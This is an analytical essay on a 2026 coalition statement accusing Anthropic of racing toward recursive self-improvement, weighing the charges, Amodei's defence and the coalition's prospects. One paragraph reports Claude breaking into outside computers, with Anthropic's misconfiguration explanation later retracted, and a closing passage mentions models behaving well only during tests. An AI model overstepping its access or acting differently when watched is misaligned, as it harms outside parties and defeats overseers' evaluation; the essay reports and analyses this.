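Torres had argued that Soares's and Verdon's movements belong to a single ideology descended from eugenics. Holly Elmore, who called a founder of Mechanize a traitor for speeding up automation, is on the list with Verdon, who made acceleration a slogan. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, admitted that "people in this coalition disagree on almost everything" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *'Not a safe AI company': MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*).

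Verdon's followers and MIRI could each sign with a different danger in mind. The first sentence mentions two dangers of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of building better ones. It could concentrate power, and it could escape human control. Verdon's followers have always feared the first and tended to dismiss the second, which is MIRI's main fear. The ethics side is less well represented than the coverage suggests. Gebru, Bender, Buolamwini and Mitchell are not among the hundred or so people the organisers name.

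*Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) describes a gap between Anthropic's safety branding and its conduct. It makes three charges, and the evidence for them varies.

People disagree over whether Anthropic can justify racing to build what it warns about, but hardly anyone disputes the facts. Calvin had pointed out that, by Anthropic's own account, Claude now leads 26 per cent of the company's AI development tasks. METR estimated in early November that AI was improving at Anthropic about twice as fast as a year before, in large part because AI was speeding up the work. The organisers add that Anthropic presents self-improvement to investors as a core advantage.

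The signers accuse Anthropic of weakening its safety pledges, and it did drop its unilateral commitment. But their claim that it did so "quietly" is doubtful, because Khlaaf had criticised the change at the time as a "strategic announcement" meant to show that the company was open for business.

The leaked draft federal bill supports the charge that Anthropic lobbies for self-serving rules, but Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than California passed, which counts against the charge. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) rates the draft bill as stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways, weaker in others, and perhaps no better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would override.

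### The case for Anthropic

Amodei's fullest defence came four weeks before the statement, in a reply to Calvin, who had listed nine things Anthropic had done that, in Calvin's view, a safety company should not do. Amodei called some of them mistakes, such as a letter telling Congress that Claude's break-ins to outside computers resulted from a misconfiguration and were not evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retracted that explanation. Amodei described others, such as $500 billion in computing deals, as ordinary business for a company that wants to be at the frontier.

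He still argues mainly that a careful company at the frontier puts pressure on its rivals, which he calls the "race to the top". He then listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including strict filters against biological weapons, the delayed release of its Mythos model, a dispute with the Pentagon and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these were costly but suspects that other considerations forced several of them. He thinks Anthropic may be the best of the available companies and still not be good enough.

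This is a respectable position, and some safety researchers act on it by working at Anthropic. Others want the company to stop anyway. Geoffrey Irving, who leads the new alignment organisation Resolution, told Vox that a pause by one company can't last long but is the right first step. Daniel Kokotajlo welcomed Amodei's September essay on pacing development but complained that Amodei was waiting for the others, and said "You should lead".

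A small calculation shows what they disagree about. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if Anthropic stays in front. If it stops and nobody follows, a less careful rival leads and the chance is 14 per cent. If it stops and the rivals follow, the chance is 5 per cent. When *q* is the probability that they follow, stopping gives a risk of

5*q* + 14(1 − *q*) = 14 − 9*q* per cent

which is below 10 only if *q* is above 4/9, or about 44 per cent. But if the rival is nearly as careful, so that its lead would mean a risk of 11 per cent, stopping is better whenever *q* is above about 17 per cent. All these numbers are invented. The case for staying in the race depends on Anthropic being a good deal safer than the company that would replace it, and that is exactly what the statement's signers deny.

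Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". That could be true even if Anthropic is the most careful company, because it may also be the most likely to build superintelligence first. If it has a 60 per cent chance of being first, and a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it is, it adds 6 percentage points to the total risk. A rival that is twice as dangerous but has only a 20 per cent chance of being first adds 4.

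Soares's argument is narrower than his organisation's reputation would suggest. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he says he is unsure whether it is moral to build a deadly technology more safely than a competitor would. But he thinks anyone who takes on that responsibility must also do everything possible to change the circumstances, and that Anthropic has not. He complains that when a television interviewer asked Amodei whether AI could kill all humans, Amodei began by talking about what Coxon had really meant.

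At the stock exchange on 19 November, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace its training, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". Taken literally, this is a promise to wait even if competitors don't, which is close to the commitment that the February policy removed. He gave no threshold, and nobody outside the company could tell when the promise applied. That day, more than 100 people, including Coxon, protested outside Anthropic's headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement.

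The company's structure offers some protection. A trust with no duty to make money for shareholders can appoint four of the seven directors. But the seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders can dissolve the trust, as NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) explains. The staff of about 5,300 hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, an average of some $44 million each, though the distribution must be very unequal. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School fears that founders and employees could combine against the trust in a dispute over, say, a few extra months of testing. Pitchford and colleagues would expect newly rich members to want gentler rules, but nobody yet knows whether they will.

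### Did some groups agree but stay silent?

Hendrycks has also claimed that some groups privately agreed with the statement but did not sign because they feared for their relationships or their funding. He named no groups, so outsiders can't check the claim with them. He also has an interest in making the claim, since it implies that the coalition is larger than the list of signatories.

The claim is still plausible, because Anthropic's staff and founders may soon become some of the largest donors in AI safety, and evaluators need the company's permission to examine its models. The organisers list no signers from METR, Redwood Research or Apollo Research. But fear is only one explanation. An evaluator may not sign because it wants to seem impartial, which is arguably part of its job, and others may think Anthropic is better than its rivals.

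Irving's signature is some evidence against a general fear of funders, because he signed just after Resolution received its large grant from Coefficient Giving, which has ties to Anthropic. Perhaps signing was less risky for him because Resolution already had so much money. The people with most to fear would be those whose next grant is undecided.

A survey could estimate how many researchers have avoided criticising AI companies because of funding, without requiring any of them to admit it. Half of a large sample would see four harmless statements about their work and report only how many are true. The other half would see the same four and a fifth: "I avoided criticising an AI company in public because of funding." If the averages were 2.1 and 2.3, about 20 per cent of the second group would have agreed with the added statement. The method needs several hundred answers to be at all precise,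 so it would have to survey individual researchers because there are too few organisations.

### Does a shared opponent produce shared research?

The signers promised only to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power". The statement sets up no joint project, fund or conference, and it would be unfair to expect results by early December anyway.

The best-known venue shared by the two research communities is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which was already bringing them together at its 2026 conference, independently of the quarrel with Anthropic. Bo and her colleagues found more disagreement there about methods than about dangers. A shared opponent does little to resolve disagreements about methods. Someone who distrusts interviews or thought experiments has no reason to trust them more because the person using them has signed the same statement.

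The coalition would also split over what should happen next. If Anthropic stopped tomorrow, Soares would want every other company to stop too, while Verdon would presumably want them to continue. Open-source developers might be content if Anthropic published its models, which would horrify many of the safety researchers on the list.

Safety and ethics researchers have more to work on together if they leave the accelerationists out. The dispute over the leaked bill raised a practical question for both groups about what an independent evaluator must be able to show before the law relies on its judgement. Safety researchers would want the evaluator to detect models that behave well only during tests. Ethics researchers have more experience of auditing products that companies would prefer to keep closed, and of finding out who was harmed. If Congress takes up licensing for evaluators in 2027,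 standards drafted by only one of these communities would miss faults that the other knows how to look for.
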